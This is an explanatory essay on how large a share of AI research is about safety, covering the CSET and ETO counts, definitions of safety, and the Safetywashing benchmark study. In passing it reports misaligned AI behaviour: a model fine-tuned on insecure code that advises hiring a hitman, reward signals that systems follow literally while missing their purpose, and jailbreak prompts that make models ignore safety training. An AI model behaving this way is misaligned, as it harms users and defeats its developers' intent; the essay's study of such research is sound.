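# The share of AI safety work in AI research, and whether regulation could raise it

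## The two claims and the terms they use

AI safety research tries to find, prevent and reduce unintended behaviour in AI systems. It is a small part of AI research, most of which is about making systems more capable or putting them to new uses.

People who write about AI policy often make two claims about safety research together. The first, a measurement, is that safety makes up a very small share of what AI researchers publish. The second, a causal forecast, is that if regulators required AI systems to be robust and interpretable, researchers would work more on both properties, and safety's share of the literature would grow.

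The two claims need different evidence. Counting settles the measurement, once someone has decided what to count, and the law has no bearing on it. The forecast is harder to test because it requires comparing research under a legal requirement with the research that would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Either claim can be true while the other is false. If safety turned out to be a tenth of all AI papers, a new legal requirement could still raise it to a fifth. If it were half a per cent, the same requirement might produce only more compliance paperwork and leave the share unchanged.

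Toner and Acharya (2022), two researchers at Georgetown University, estimated in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that safety might make up less than one per cent of AI research. Newer counts, among them *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* and Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), put safety's share at roughly six to eight per cent of the papers that leading AI conferences accept, which are a different and much smaller body of literature.

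### Where AI research appears

AI researchers usually post a finished paper first as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv, which doesn't require peer review, and then submit it to a conference. In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences and publish in journals, but in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote), conference proceedings carry most of the prestige. The three large conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

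Machine-learning conferences have grown very large. ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, and accepted between 26 and 33 per cent of them throughout that period, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). *Rejoinder* (2026) reports that ICML 2026 drew 26,600 valid submissions, more than any previous machine-learning conference.

Each submission gets about three reviews from other researchers, and the verdicts are noisy. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) recounts two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Acceptance at a leading conference is therefore a poor measure of a paper's quality, though it is still a usable rule for deciding which papers to count.

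These conferences account for only a small share of AI publications, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, including about 124,000 journal articles, 62,000 conference papers and 62,000 preprints. By Silva's tally, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted about 8,900 papers that year, equivalent to 3.5 per cent of the total.

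Developers of large models also describe them in technical reports and blog posts on their own websites, usually without peer review. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists such reports and posts, along with preprints and workshop papers, as a large part of safety work that a conference count misses. Some work is never published. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that companies build the most advanced models behind trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements, and that academics cannot reproduce the largest of them to run experiments.

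### Numerator, denominator, period

A safety share is a fraction:

safety share = safety papers ÷ all papers, in a stated body of literature over a stated period

The denominator matters more than one might expect. Here is a small case that has nothing to do with safety. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers. It had received 19,525 valid submissions, but only 13,763 of those got as far as a decision, because authors withdrew some and the organisers turned others away without review. The acceptance rate is therefore 27 per cent or 39 per cent, depending on which total one divides by. (All three counts come from the conference's own retrospective, which *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites.)

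The gap can be far wider for safety. If researchers had published exactly a thousand safety papers in 2024, all of them at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, safety would make up 11 per cent of the 8,900 papers those conferences accepted, but 0.4 per cent of the 258,000 publications in Stanford HAI's count.

The total number of AI papers depends on which bibliographic database is used to count them, because databases differ in how well they cover preprints. For this reason, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* used Semantic Scholar instead of OpenAlex, the database behind Stanford HAI's figures. The paper still found no match for 23 per cent of ICLR submissions, mostly rejected papers whose authors never posted them as preprints.

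The period matters because the number of safety papers and the number of all AI papers are both growing. If safety papers multiply by a factor *g* over some period, and all AI papers by a factor *h*, then the share multiplies by *g*/*h*. If both triple, the share stays the same. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports something similar, with safety research growing fast but AI research as a whole growing fast too. If a share has been rising, a figure pooled over several years will also be lower than the figure for the last year.

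The safety share would also rise if companies stopped publishing their work on capabilities, because the denominator would shrink even if the number of safety papers stayed the same. This is a realistic possibility, since Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) already described big technology companies as publishing less and keeping their breakthroughs to themselves.

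The numerator is the number of safety papers, but there is no agreed definition of a safety paper. A broad definition covers any research on making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects, including research on fairness. A frontier definition covers only research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Silva describes the choice between definitions as a design decision, which seems right because a person or machine sorting the papers has to apply a definition written beforehand.

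### Robustness, interpretability, explainability, alignment

Robustness is how well a system keeps working under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. Toner and Acharya describe the classic example, in which a few small stickers that a human driver would hardly notice can make a machine-learning system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Robustness can also fail without an attacker. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans might do badly on scans from another hospital with different machines.

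Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Anyone with the model can look inside, but they will find rows of numbers that are hard to make sense of, so the usual phrase "black box" is slightly inaccurate, as Toner and Acharya explain. An interpretability researcher might work out which patterns in a picture make a particular part of a photo-labeling network respond. Zeiler and Fergus published an early method for doing this in 2014, and their paper became a standard reference.

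Explainability covers methods that give a person reasons for a model's output, whether or not those reasons describe its inner workings. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Hadfield recounts. An explainability method might tell the applicant that two missed payments counted most against her. That could be true and useful to her without helping the bank understand what the network computes. Many writers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, but the difference matters for the forecast because a law that entitles people to reasons creates a need for explanations, which a firm may be able to supply without learning anything about the inside of its model.

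Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Hadfield gives a strange example of misalignment. When a publicly available language model is trained further on many examples of insecure computer code, it gets good at writing such code, as expected, but it also starts advising users who are unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. Nobody asked for this behaviour or fully understands why it happens. A more ordinary cause of misalignment is the reward signal, the score that a system learns to maximise in training. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, observe that this signal usually fails to capture everything the designers wanted, so the system can end up following its instructions literally but missing their purpose.

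The forecast is about requirements for robustness and interpretability, not alignment. Whether it comes true could therefore depend on the definition of safety used in the count. If a law led carmakers to fund a great deal of research on recognizing stop signs, the safety share would rise under a broad definition but might not change under a frontier one.

### What people use the share for

People who cite the share mostly use it as a sign that safety is neglected. Bengio and colleagues, a group of 25 that includes some of the best-known researchers in the field, cite an estimate that one to three per cent of AI publications are on safety, and immediately say that the field must reorient. They then ask major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Later in the paper, they argue for regulation on the grounds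 that legal liability, together with safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits) and evaluations that have consequences, would give companies an incentive to invest in safety.

One can accept that AI safety is neglected and should get more funding without accepting that regulation would raise its share of research. In an article about a similarly low estimate, Semafor's columnist wrote that elected officials who care about AI safety would likely achieve more by spending public money on basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill. A low share has therefore been used to argue both for and against regulation. The share alone doesn't show how a law would affect research, so any forecast of that effect needs its own support.

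Parts of that support sound plausible. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* lists funding conditions, the cost of research tools, market demand and company policies among the factors that affect which projects researchers choose. A legal requirement could influence their choices through several of these. Toner and Acharya themselves wondered whether the prospect of a legal right to explanation had sped up European research on explaining AI decisions.

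Whether the requirement or the research comes first is unclear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *AI Regulation*, his opening statement at a US Senate hearing, proposed removing from the market any system that breaks certain rules, for instance by defaming people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He said developers might reply that preventing this is too hard, and answered, "This is no excuse." His proposal is close to the forecast, in which the law requires the property now and developers then find the methods. But in the same statement Russell expected researchers to eventually develop provably safe AI, which governments could *then* make mandatory, so there the research comes first. That order has precedents. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* points to Volvo, which began fitting three-point seat belts as standard in 1959, nine years before American federal law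 required belts in new cars. A rise in safety research around the time of a new law therefore wouldn't by itself show that the law caused it.

### Whether the amount is enough, or the work any good

Even if everyone agreed on the share, they wouldn't know whether there is enough safety research, because that depends on how hard the problems are, which the percentage doesn't measure. Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Semafor reports that people who think the risks are overblown consider tens of thousands of safety papers in five years a lot for such a young technology, and ask how many papers on car safety anyone wrote before the Model T. The car comparison is a bit glib, but a small share of a huge literature can be a large number of papers, and no one has a good argument for what the right number would be.

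The share also doesn't measure quality. A paper that settles an important question counts the same as one that repeats a known attack on a slightly different dataset. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, warns of "safety-washing", which means presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. A paper that does this may well be counted as safety research if its abstract uses the right words. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which counted the papers, recommends improving the quality and relevance of safety research rather than only increasing the number of papers.

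A count of papers is also a rough guide to effort. One paper might take a student two months, while another might take a company team a year and a great deal of computing power. According to Semafor, companies would also say that they build safety into the rest of their work. If an engineer spends a year making a model harder to misuse but publishes nothing about it, the share doesn't change.

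## Where "under one per cent" comes from

The figure comes from a data brief that Toner and Acharya published in February 2022 at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They mainly wanted to see where safety research was appearing within machine learning, which countries produced it and how fast it was growing. They mention the percentage in only one sentence of their conclusion.

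### How they found the papers

A search for the phrase "AI safety" would miss a lot of relevant work. For example, a paper on data poisoning (tampering with training data so that a model learns the wrong thing) may never use the phrase. Toner and Acharya therefore started from CSET's Map of Science, which draws on six collections of scholarly literature, including Web of Science, arXiv and a large Chinese database. CSET had grouped the papers into clusters by their citations. Papers that cite one another tend to be about the same thing, even if their vocabulary differs.

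They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out what its goal should be, often from people's behaviour or feedback, instead of maximising a score its designers wrote down. They drew up a list of keywords for each area. The robustness list included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". The interpretability list contained only "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". They left out "distributional shift", the usual name for what happens when a model meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, because researchers use the term throughout machine learning.

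Toner and Acharya used the keywords to find 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Many had little to do with safety. Some were about spelling correction, probably because "error correction" was on the robustness list. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13 clusters. For each of these, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers to estimate what fraction of the cluster was relevant. They dropped every cluster below 40 per cent, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

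All five clusters they threw out at this last step were candidates for interpretability. One had no theme they could find, with papers on negotiation and on English classes. Another was about "disentanglement", which means training a model so that its internal variables line up with real-world concepts. This makes a model easier to interpret, but people often do it for other reasons. They write that deciding what counted as interpretability was far more of a judgement call than deciding what counted as robustness.

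A comparison with an earlier count suggests that the clusters helped. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) used only keywords to search three databases for safety papers published between 1985 and 2019, adjusting the queries until about 90 per cent of the results were relevant. Juric and colleagues had to leave out verification (showing that a system meets its specification) because they couldn't find a query that returned clean enough results. Toner and Acharya found a cluster of 781 papers on testing and verifying machine-learning systems. Juric and colleagues reported a steep rise in safety research after 2015, but they didn't compare it with AI research as a whole.

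### The division

For the denominator, Toner and Acharya took every cluster in which more than half of the papers were about AI. There were nearly 2,000 of these, with over 1.9 million papers. The division is then

15,197 ÷ 1,900,000 ≈ 0.80 per cent

This counts every paper in the eight clusters as a safety paper, although their own samples had shown that some weren't. One can correct for that by multiplying the size of each cluster by the fraction they judged relevant:

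| Area | What the papers are mostly about | Papers | Estimated relevant | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, interpretable | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
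| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% | 1,095 |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% | 270 |
| Total | | 15,197 | 84% | 12,736 |

That gives about 12,700 relevant papers, and a share of 0.67 per cent.

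Each relevance estimate has a margin of error of ten percentage points. If all eight were ten points too high, the share would be 0.59 per cent, and if all eight were too low by as much as the margin allows, it would be 0.74 per cent. Random sampling errors wouldn't normally all be in the same direction, so the real uncertainty from this source is smaller. The brief's main table also disagrees with its appendix on two clusters. The table gives 81 per cent for inferring goals from behaviour and feedback and 62 per cent for people teaching robots, while the appendix gives 56 and 59. Using the appendix figures lowers the total to about 12,400 papers and the share to 0.65 per cent, so the discrepancy hardly changes the result.

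Toner and Acharya wrote that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent of AI research overall", though people who repeat the number often drop the "may". They also asked readers to treat the brief as "an initial, exploratory look at this area rather than a definitive analysis".

### What the search missed, and what it let in

The margins of sampling error matter much less than the safety papers that the search missed. Toner and Acharya sampled only from the 13 shortlisted clusters, which left out almost all of the 1.9 million papers, including those in any cluster where only 4 per cent of papers contained a keyword. They expected many relevant papers to be among those left out. For example, a paper on reward learning that used deep reinforcement learning might sit in a cluster of ordinary deep-reinforcement-learning papers.

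If just one in 300 of the papers outside the eight clusters were about safety, the share would reach one per cent, and if one in 75 were, it would reach two. The brief doesn't estimate how many such papers there are, so "less than one per cent" is plausible but not at all secure.

The effect can be calculated for a few of the excluded papers. By the brief's own relevance estimates, the five clusters excluded at the last step contain about 530 relevant papers, which would raise the share from 0.67 to 0.70 per cent. Toner and Acharya also describe a cluster of 1,268 papers and books on the future of AI, of which they judged 41 per cent relevant. They left it out of their count of 15,197 papers because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. The cluster includes popular and philosophical books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but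 also one of the best-known papers in AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues tried to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that researchers could work on.

Counting only three areas also lowers the result. Juric and colleagues had searched for fairness and privacy as well, and Toner and Acharya say that their three categories don't cover all of AI safety.

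Other choices raise the share. The most doubtful is the inclusion of the three reward-learning clusters, which hold 4,039 papers, more than a quarter of the total. A large part of this work is imitation learning, in which a robot watches somebody do a task, such as stacking cups, and then tries to copy it. This isn't obviously safety research. Toner and Acharya call its inclusion a borderline decision, and they had the impression that much of the work in these clusters was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Without the three clusters, the weighted share falls to 0.52 per cent.

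Someone using a frontier definition of safety would probably exclude even more papers. The largest cluster, with 29 per cent of all the papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. In one of the papers that introduced the idea, Szegedy and colleagues (2014) altered photographs of a school bus and a dog so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference, and their image classifier confidently labelled both as ostriches. This is a real failure of robustness and may well matter for advanced systems, but most people working on it were studying image classifiers, not loss of control over AI.

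These errors don't cancel in any calculable way. On a broad definition, the samples limit the number of papers wrongly included to a few thousand at most, but nothing puts a comparable limit on the number missed. The true share on that definition was therefore more likely above 0.67 per cent than below it.

### A denominator full of applied AI

The denominator includes clusters that Toner and Acharya rejected. Besides spelling correction, they mention visual navigation and electronic health records. At least half of the papers in each of these clusters were about AI, so the clusters count toward the 1.9 million, though not toward the 15,197.

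The total behind "under one per cent" includes papers that apply AI without making it more capable, so the figure doesn't mean that there are a hundred papers on making AI more powerful for every paper on making it safe. For example, a hospital team might train a standard model to predict which patients will be back within a month. Their paper counts as AI research and slightly lowers the safety share, but it doesn't make AI systems in general more capable, and the team wouldn't otherwise have written one on alignment. If half of the 1.9 million papers were applications like this, and none of the safety papers were, safety would make up 1.3 per cent of the rest. If nine-tenths were applications, it would make up 6.7 per cent. Both fractions are invented, because the brief doesn't separate applications from other AI research.

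The denominator also contains papers that aren't about AI, because a whole cluster is included if slightly more than half of its papers are. In the weighted share of 0.67 per cent, the numerator has been corrected for irrelevant papers but the denominator has not. If a fifth of the 1.9 million papers were not about AI, removing them would raise the share to 0.84 per cent. But the excluded clusters must also contain some AI papers, and adding those would lower the share again.

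The papers also span many years. One of the most-cited papers in the reward-learning clusters dates from 2000, while the robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014 and only began to grow quickly around 2017. The share across the whole pool is therefore probably lower than the share for 2020 alone.

The main problem with this denominator for the forecast is that the share would respond little to regulation. By the counts already given for 2024, the papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted were equivalent to 3.5 per cent of all AI publications. If every one of them had been a safety paper, and nobody else had published any, the share would still have been only 3.5 per cent. A law could therefore transform what the leading machine-learning researchers work on and barely move the share. The share could even fall while the law was working, if hospitals, banks and farms took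 up AI quickly enough and wrote papers about it.

The estimate is also old. Toner and Acharya used the map from before a major update in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The update dissolved the eight clusters. Toner and Acharya list the nearest equivalents in the new map, but nobody can use them to repeat the original count exactly.

### How the number travelled

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave a higher figure. It said that approximately 2 per cent of papers at top machine-learning venues were relevant to safety, and that most of the rest were about building more powerful systems more quickly. For the 2 per cent it cites only ETO's research almanac, which is itself a CSET project. It gives no source for its claim about the rest.

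The denominator isn't consistent, either. Another version of the same paper, which recommends that AI companies have at least 30 per cent of their research scientists working on safety, says that 2 per cent of *published AI research* is related to safety. The same percentage could be right for both bodies of literature only by coincidence.

A later count suggests that 2 per cent may have been too low for leading venues. *Brainrot* (2026) puts the share at about 9 per cent for 2022 and 12 per cent for 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. By that count, the claim was already far too low when Hendrycks and colleagues made it, but *Brainrot* defines safety broadly, and information hazards are the dominant topic.

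Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that research should improve safety *relative to* general capabilities if it is to reduce the overall risk. Their example is training a model to satisfy its users, which makes it less likely to produce toxic language but also better at reasoning, planning and writing code. By this standard, some research on learning from human feedback might not qualify as safety research. The standard would also be hard to apply in a count, because you usually can't tell from a title and abstract how much a method improved capabilities along with safety.

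The range of one to three per cent appeared later. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave no percentage and wrote only that far less was going into safety than into making AI systems more powerful. They added the range in the revised paper, which *Science* published in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, citing the CSET brief and ETO's almanac as it stood on 12 February 2024.

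The brief doesn't support most of that range, because Toner and Acharya estimated *less* than one per cent, which is below even the bottom of it. The top must come from ETO's estimate or from a margin that Bengio and colleagues added. The citations also aren't independent of one another. Both sources come from CSET, and Acharya, who co-wrote the brief, is also an author of the *Science* paper. "Less than 1 percent", "approximately 2 percent" and "1-3%" all go back to this one research centre at Georgetown, though a reader who met them in different places could easily take them for three separate measurements that roughly agree.

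## What counts as a safety paper

ETO's staff had to write their own definition of AI safety because the field has no authoritative journal and the main research repositories have no single category for it. ETO's figure of about 2 per cent depends on that definition and on the machine-learning model that applies it to more than a million papers. ETO acknowledges that a different definition or model would give a different figure, and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

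### The broad definition

ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs well, and "with minimal adverse side effects", in real-world use. ETO specifies real-world use because a system that does well in the laboratory may later encounter data unlike anything in its training, or people trying to trick it.

Safety papers cover robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and testing systems where people will use them. They also cover less obvious topics, such as training the users of AI systems and building systems that coordinate well with humans.

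Several kinds of work that sound like safety research don't count. These include most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and philosophical argument about what fairness means, although an algorithm that implements a particular idea of fairness does count. Using AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as by detecting intruders on a computer network, doesn't count either. Research agendas are also excluded, which probably rules out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as are studies of AI research itself, such as Toner and Acharya's brief.

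The annotators also followed rules for borderline papers. Safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else isn't enough. The connection to safety has to be direct, too. ETO doesn't count a better training algorithm as safety research, even though it might make every system a little more reliable. If a paper doesn't state what a system is for, the annotator assumes that the system's makers don't want it to do anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, a paper on self-driving cars doesn't have to state that the cars shouldn't kill people. If a paper's relevance is still unclear, the annotator doesn't count it.

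As a rule of thumb, ETO considers papers on public policy less likely to qualify, even when they discuss AI safety, because they are mostly about incentives for developers and not about how to build safer systems. This affects the forecast about regulation. If a new law led to many papers about the law, few of them would count as safety papers, and the rest would slightly lower the safety share if they counted as AI papers.

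### Teaching a model the definition

According to ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of scholarly articles, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety or not. They chose papers that might well be relevant, including some from conferences and workshops connected with safety. Other researchers at CSET then marked 256 of the papers independently, and agreed with the original labels 75 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each labelled a random third of the papers as safety would agree on more than half of them.

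A few thousand examples aren't many for training a model, so ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers and used weak supervision, in which people write rough rules for labelling papers instead of labelling each one by hand. A rule might be that a paper with "adversarial example" in its abstract is probably about safety. ETO used 83 rules. Most were based on particular words, venues or years of publication, and 14 used groups of papers with similar titles. ETO kept a rule only if at least 74 per cent of the labels it gave were right on papers the staff had marked. The rules together gave each training paper a provisional label, and ETO trained its classifier on those labels.

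ETO then tested the classifier on papers it had held back. The classifier's precision was 73.1 per cent, so a little over a quarter of the papers it labelled as safety papers were not. Its recall was 79.8 per cent, so it missed about a fifth of the real safety papers.

This may be about as well as anyone could do with a field like AI safety. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, explain that emerging technologies are hard to classify because they cut across disciplines, change quickly and involve concepts people disagree about. Their own classifiers for cybersecurity, chip design and large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) reached a precision of 80 to 88 per cent. Safety is probably harder to define than any of these.

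The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total. Of every 100 test papers the classifier labels as safety, about 73 really are. Those 73 are about 80 per cent of all the real safety papers, so the true total is about 92, and the classifier's count is too high by less than a tenth. This estimate doesn't carry over to AI research as a whole, because the test papers aren't representative of it.

### A flat 2 per cent with a rising share inside it

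ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both times it put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research, which makes the share look steady.

It almost certainly was. The yearly number of safety papers grew by 315 per cent over the earlier period and 312 per cent over the later one, so it more than quadrupled both times. AI research as a whole grew by only 121 per cent from 2017 to 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The share for a single year therefore changed by a factor of

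4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.9

and nearly doubled in five years.

A pooled figure doesn't show the rise in the share of safety papers because it averages over all six years. ETO counted about 30,000 safety papers among about 1.2 million AI papers from 2017 to 2022, which is 2.5 per cent (the counts are rounded, which may explain why ETO reports 2 per cent). If the yearly numbers of safety papers and AI papers each grew at a constant rate, there would have been about 2,200 safety papers among 130,000 AI papers in 2017, or 1.7 per cent, and about 9,100 among 287,000 in 2022, or 3.2 per cent. The pooled figure would then have been too low as an estimate of the share in 2022.

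ETO has since updated its Research Almanac, the online tool behind these figures, to cover 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety papers for the United States, 21 per cent of the world total, so the world total is about 56,000. It also lists 459,932 AI papers with Chinese authors, 25 per cent of all AI papers, so the world total is about 1.84 million. Safety papers therefore make up about 3 per cent of AI papers.

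The step from 2 to 3 per cent cannot be read as pure growth, because the underlying data also changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better information on authors' affiliations, and ETO had also changed its data sources in 2025. The American figures show how much such changes can matter. In the edition for 2018 to 2023, American authors accounted for 30 per cent of 45,000 papers, or about 13,500. In the newest edition they account for 11,829, even though the period has moved forward a year and American output was growing.

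Comparing the growth of safety and AI papers within the newest edition avoids most of this problem:

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI papers | Growth in safety papers | Growth in AI papers | Yearly share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% | 1.2 |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% | 2.1 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% | 1.7 |
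| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% | 1.5 |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 |

The safety share also rose in Canada, France, Italy and Japan, the other four countries for which the Almanac lists both figures. But China and India hold the world figure down because they have the lowest safety shares, together produce about 35 per cent of AI papers, and are increasing their AI output faster than the other countries in the table. The Chinese figures need extra caution because the Almanac leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

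### The frontier definition, and ordinary engineering

Someone mainly worried about losing control of very capable AI would say that even 2 per cent is much too high an estimate of safety's share of AI research. ETO's notable clusters of safety research include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A frontier definition, limited to highly capable systems, would leave out most of that work, much of which is about credit scores, hiring tools and image classifiers.

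ETO's researchers chose the broad definition to include as many plausible ideas of AI safety as they could. Semafor reported that some people in the field had criticized the expansion of "AI safety" to include problems such as bias, while others had praised it.

A frontier count would include some papers that ETO's count leaves out. For example, most people would consider a research agenda for aligning highly capable models a frontier safety paper, but ETO would usually exclude it.

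In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad view of AI safety, as a continuation of what engineers have long done for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383 after screening. They sorted these into eight categories by the kind of risk each paper addressed. The most common category was noise and outliers in the data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes proofs about agents that modify themselves and papers on how to contain a superintelligence.

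Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field is much wider than existential risk, which seems right as a description of peer-reviewed research. But this result is partly due to their search terms. Statisticians have long used "robust" to describe methods that cope with noisy data and outliers, so a search for the word found many papers about such methods. The search also excluded most preprints and all forum posts, where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a good deal of AI safety work appears. The review therefore can't show how much frontier research there is compared with ordinary safety engineering.

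Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also screened papers by stated motivation, dropping any that didn't include a clear need for safe AI, while ETO's rules are mostly about subject matter. If two teams published nearly the same method, one to make a model safer and the other to make it more accurate on messy data, only the first team's paper would pass the screening. A count made this way can change with fashion, because authors can change their stated motivation without changing their research.

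### Seven hard cases

Here is how ETO's rules and a frontier definition would probably treat seven kinds of paper:

| Paper | Broad definition (ETO's rules) | Frontier definition |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples for image classifiers | Yes; the rules name them | Usually no |
| Training a language model on human feedback | Yes, if the paper is about alignment with people's intentions | Yes for a highly capable model, though critics would call it capability research |
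| An algorithm that makes lending decisions fairer | Yes | No |
| Differential privacy | Usually no | No |
| Machine unlearning | Depends on what the model is supposed to forget | Only if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a capable model |
| Explanations for a credit model | Yes | No |
| A study of jailbreaks | Yes | Yes |

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are the only case that is easy to classify. ETO covers them as malicious inputs, and they matter more as models become more capable.

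ETO's rule excludes most work on differential privacy from AI safety. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to a computation so that the result reveals almost nothing about any one person's data. Many readers would call this safety research, and it does protect people from a real harm.

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. ETO would probably exclude a paper on using it to delete one customer's records, because that paper is about privacy. Although the mathematics could be almost identical, a paper on making a model forget how to culture a dangerous virus would probably count under both definitions, because it is about preventing harm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count unlearning as safety research in both cases and treat privacy violations as one of the risks it addresses.

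Research on training with human feedback is even harder to classify. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that training models to satisfy their users can make them more capable as well as less toxic. ETO's annotators would have to decide whether a paper was mainly about capability or toxicity, and they consider a paper less likely to qualify if it presents gains on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) as the main evidence of its value.

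### When safety scores track capability

A paper might meet one of these definitions and still do little except make models more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for a way to measure this.

They started with a table of scores, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 benchmarks of general capability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the columns so that each had the same mean and spread. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component, or PC₁. Each model's capability score is its row of results multiplied by those weights:

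capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models they studied, this single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the capability benchmarks.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the more capable models are always safer on that benchmark, 0 means there's no relation, and −1 means the more capable models are always less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low.

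Some of their results:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising ordinary photographs that tend to fool classifiers | ImageNet-A | 0.98 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
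| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Resisting images altered by an attacker | PGD on ImageNet | −0.42 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

(For the two image benchmarks, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.)

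Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A company could therefore safetywash just by training a larger model and announcing its higher scores on these benchmarks as safety progress.

ImageNet-A and PGD both test robustness in image classifiers, and ETO would count research on either as safety work. But general skill at image recognition explains nearly all of the differences between models on ImageNet-A, while resistance to deliberate attack, which PGD tests, doesn't rise with capability in the same way. Human feedback does poorly by this test because MT-Bench is in effect another capability benchmark. The fairness benchmarks mostly do well, although a frontier definition would exclude them.

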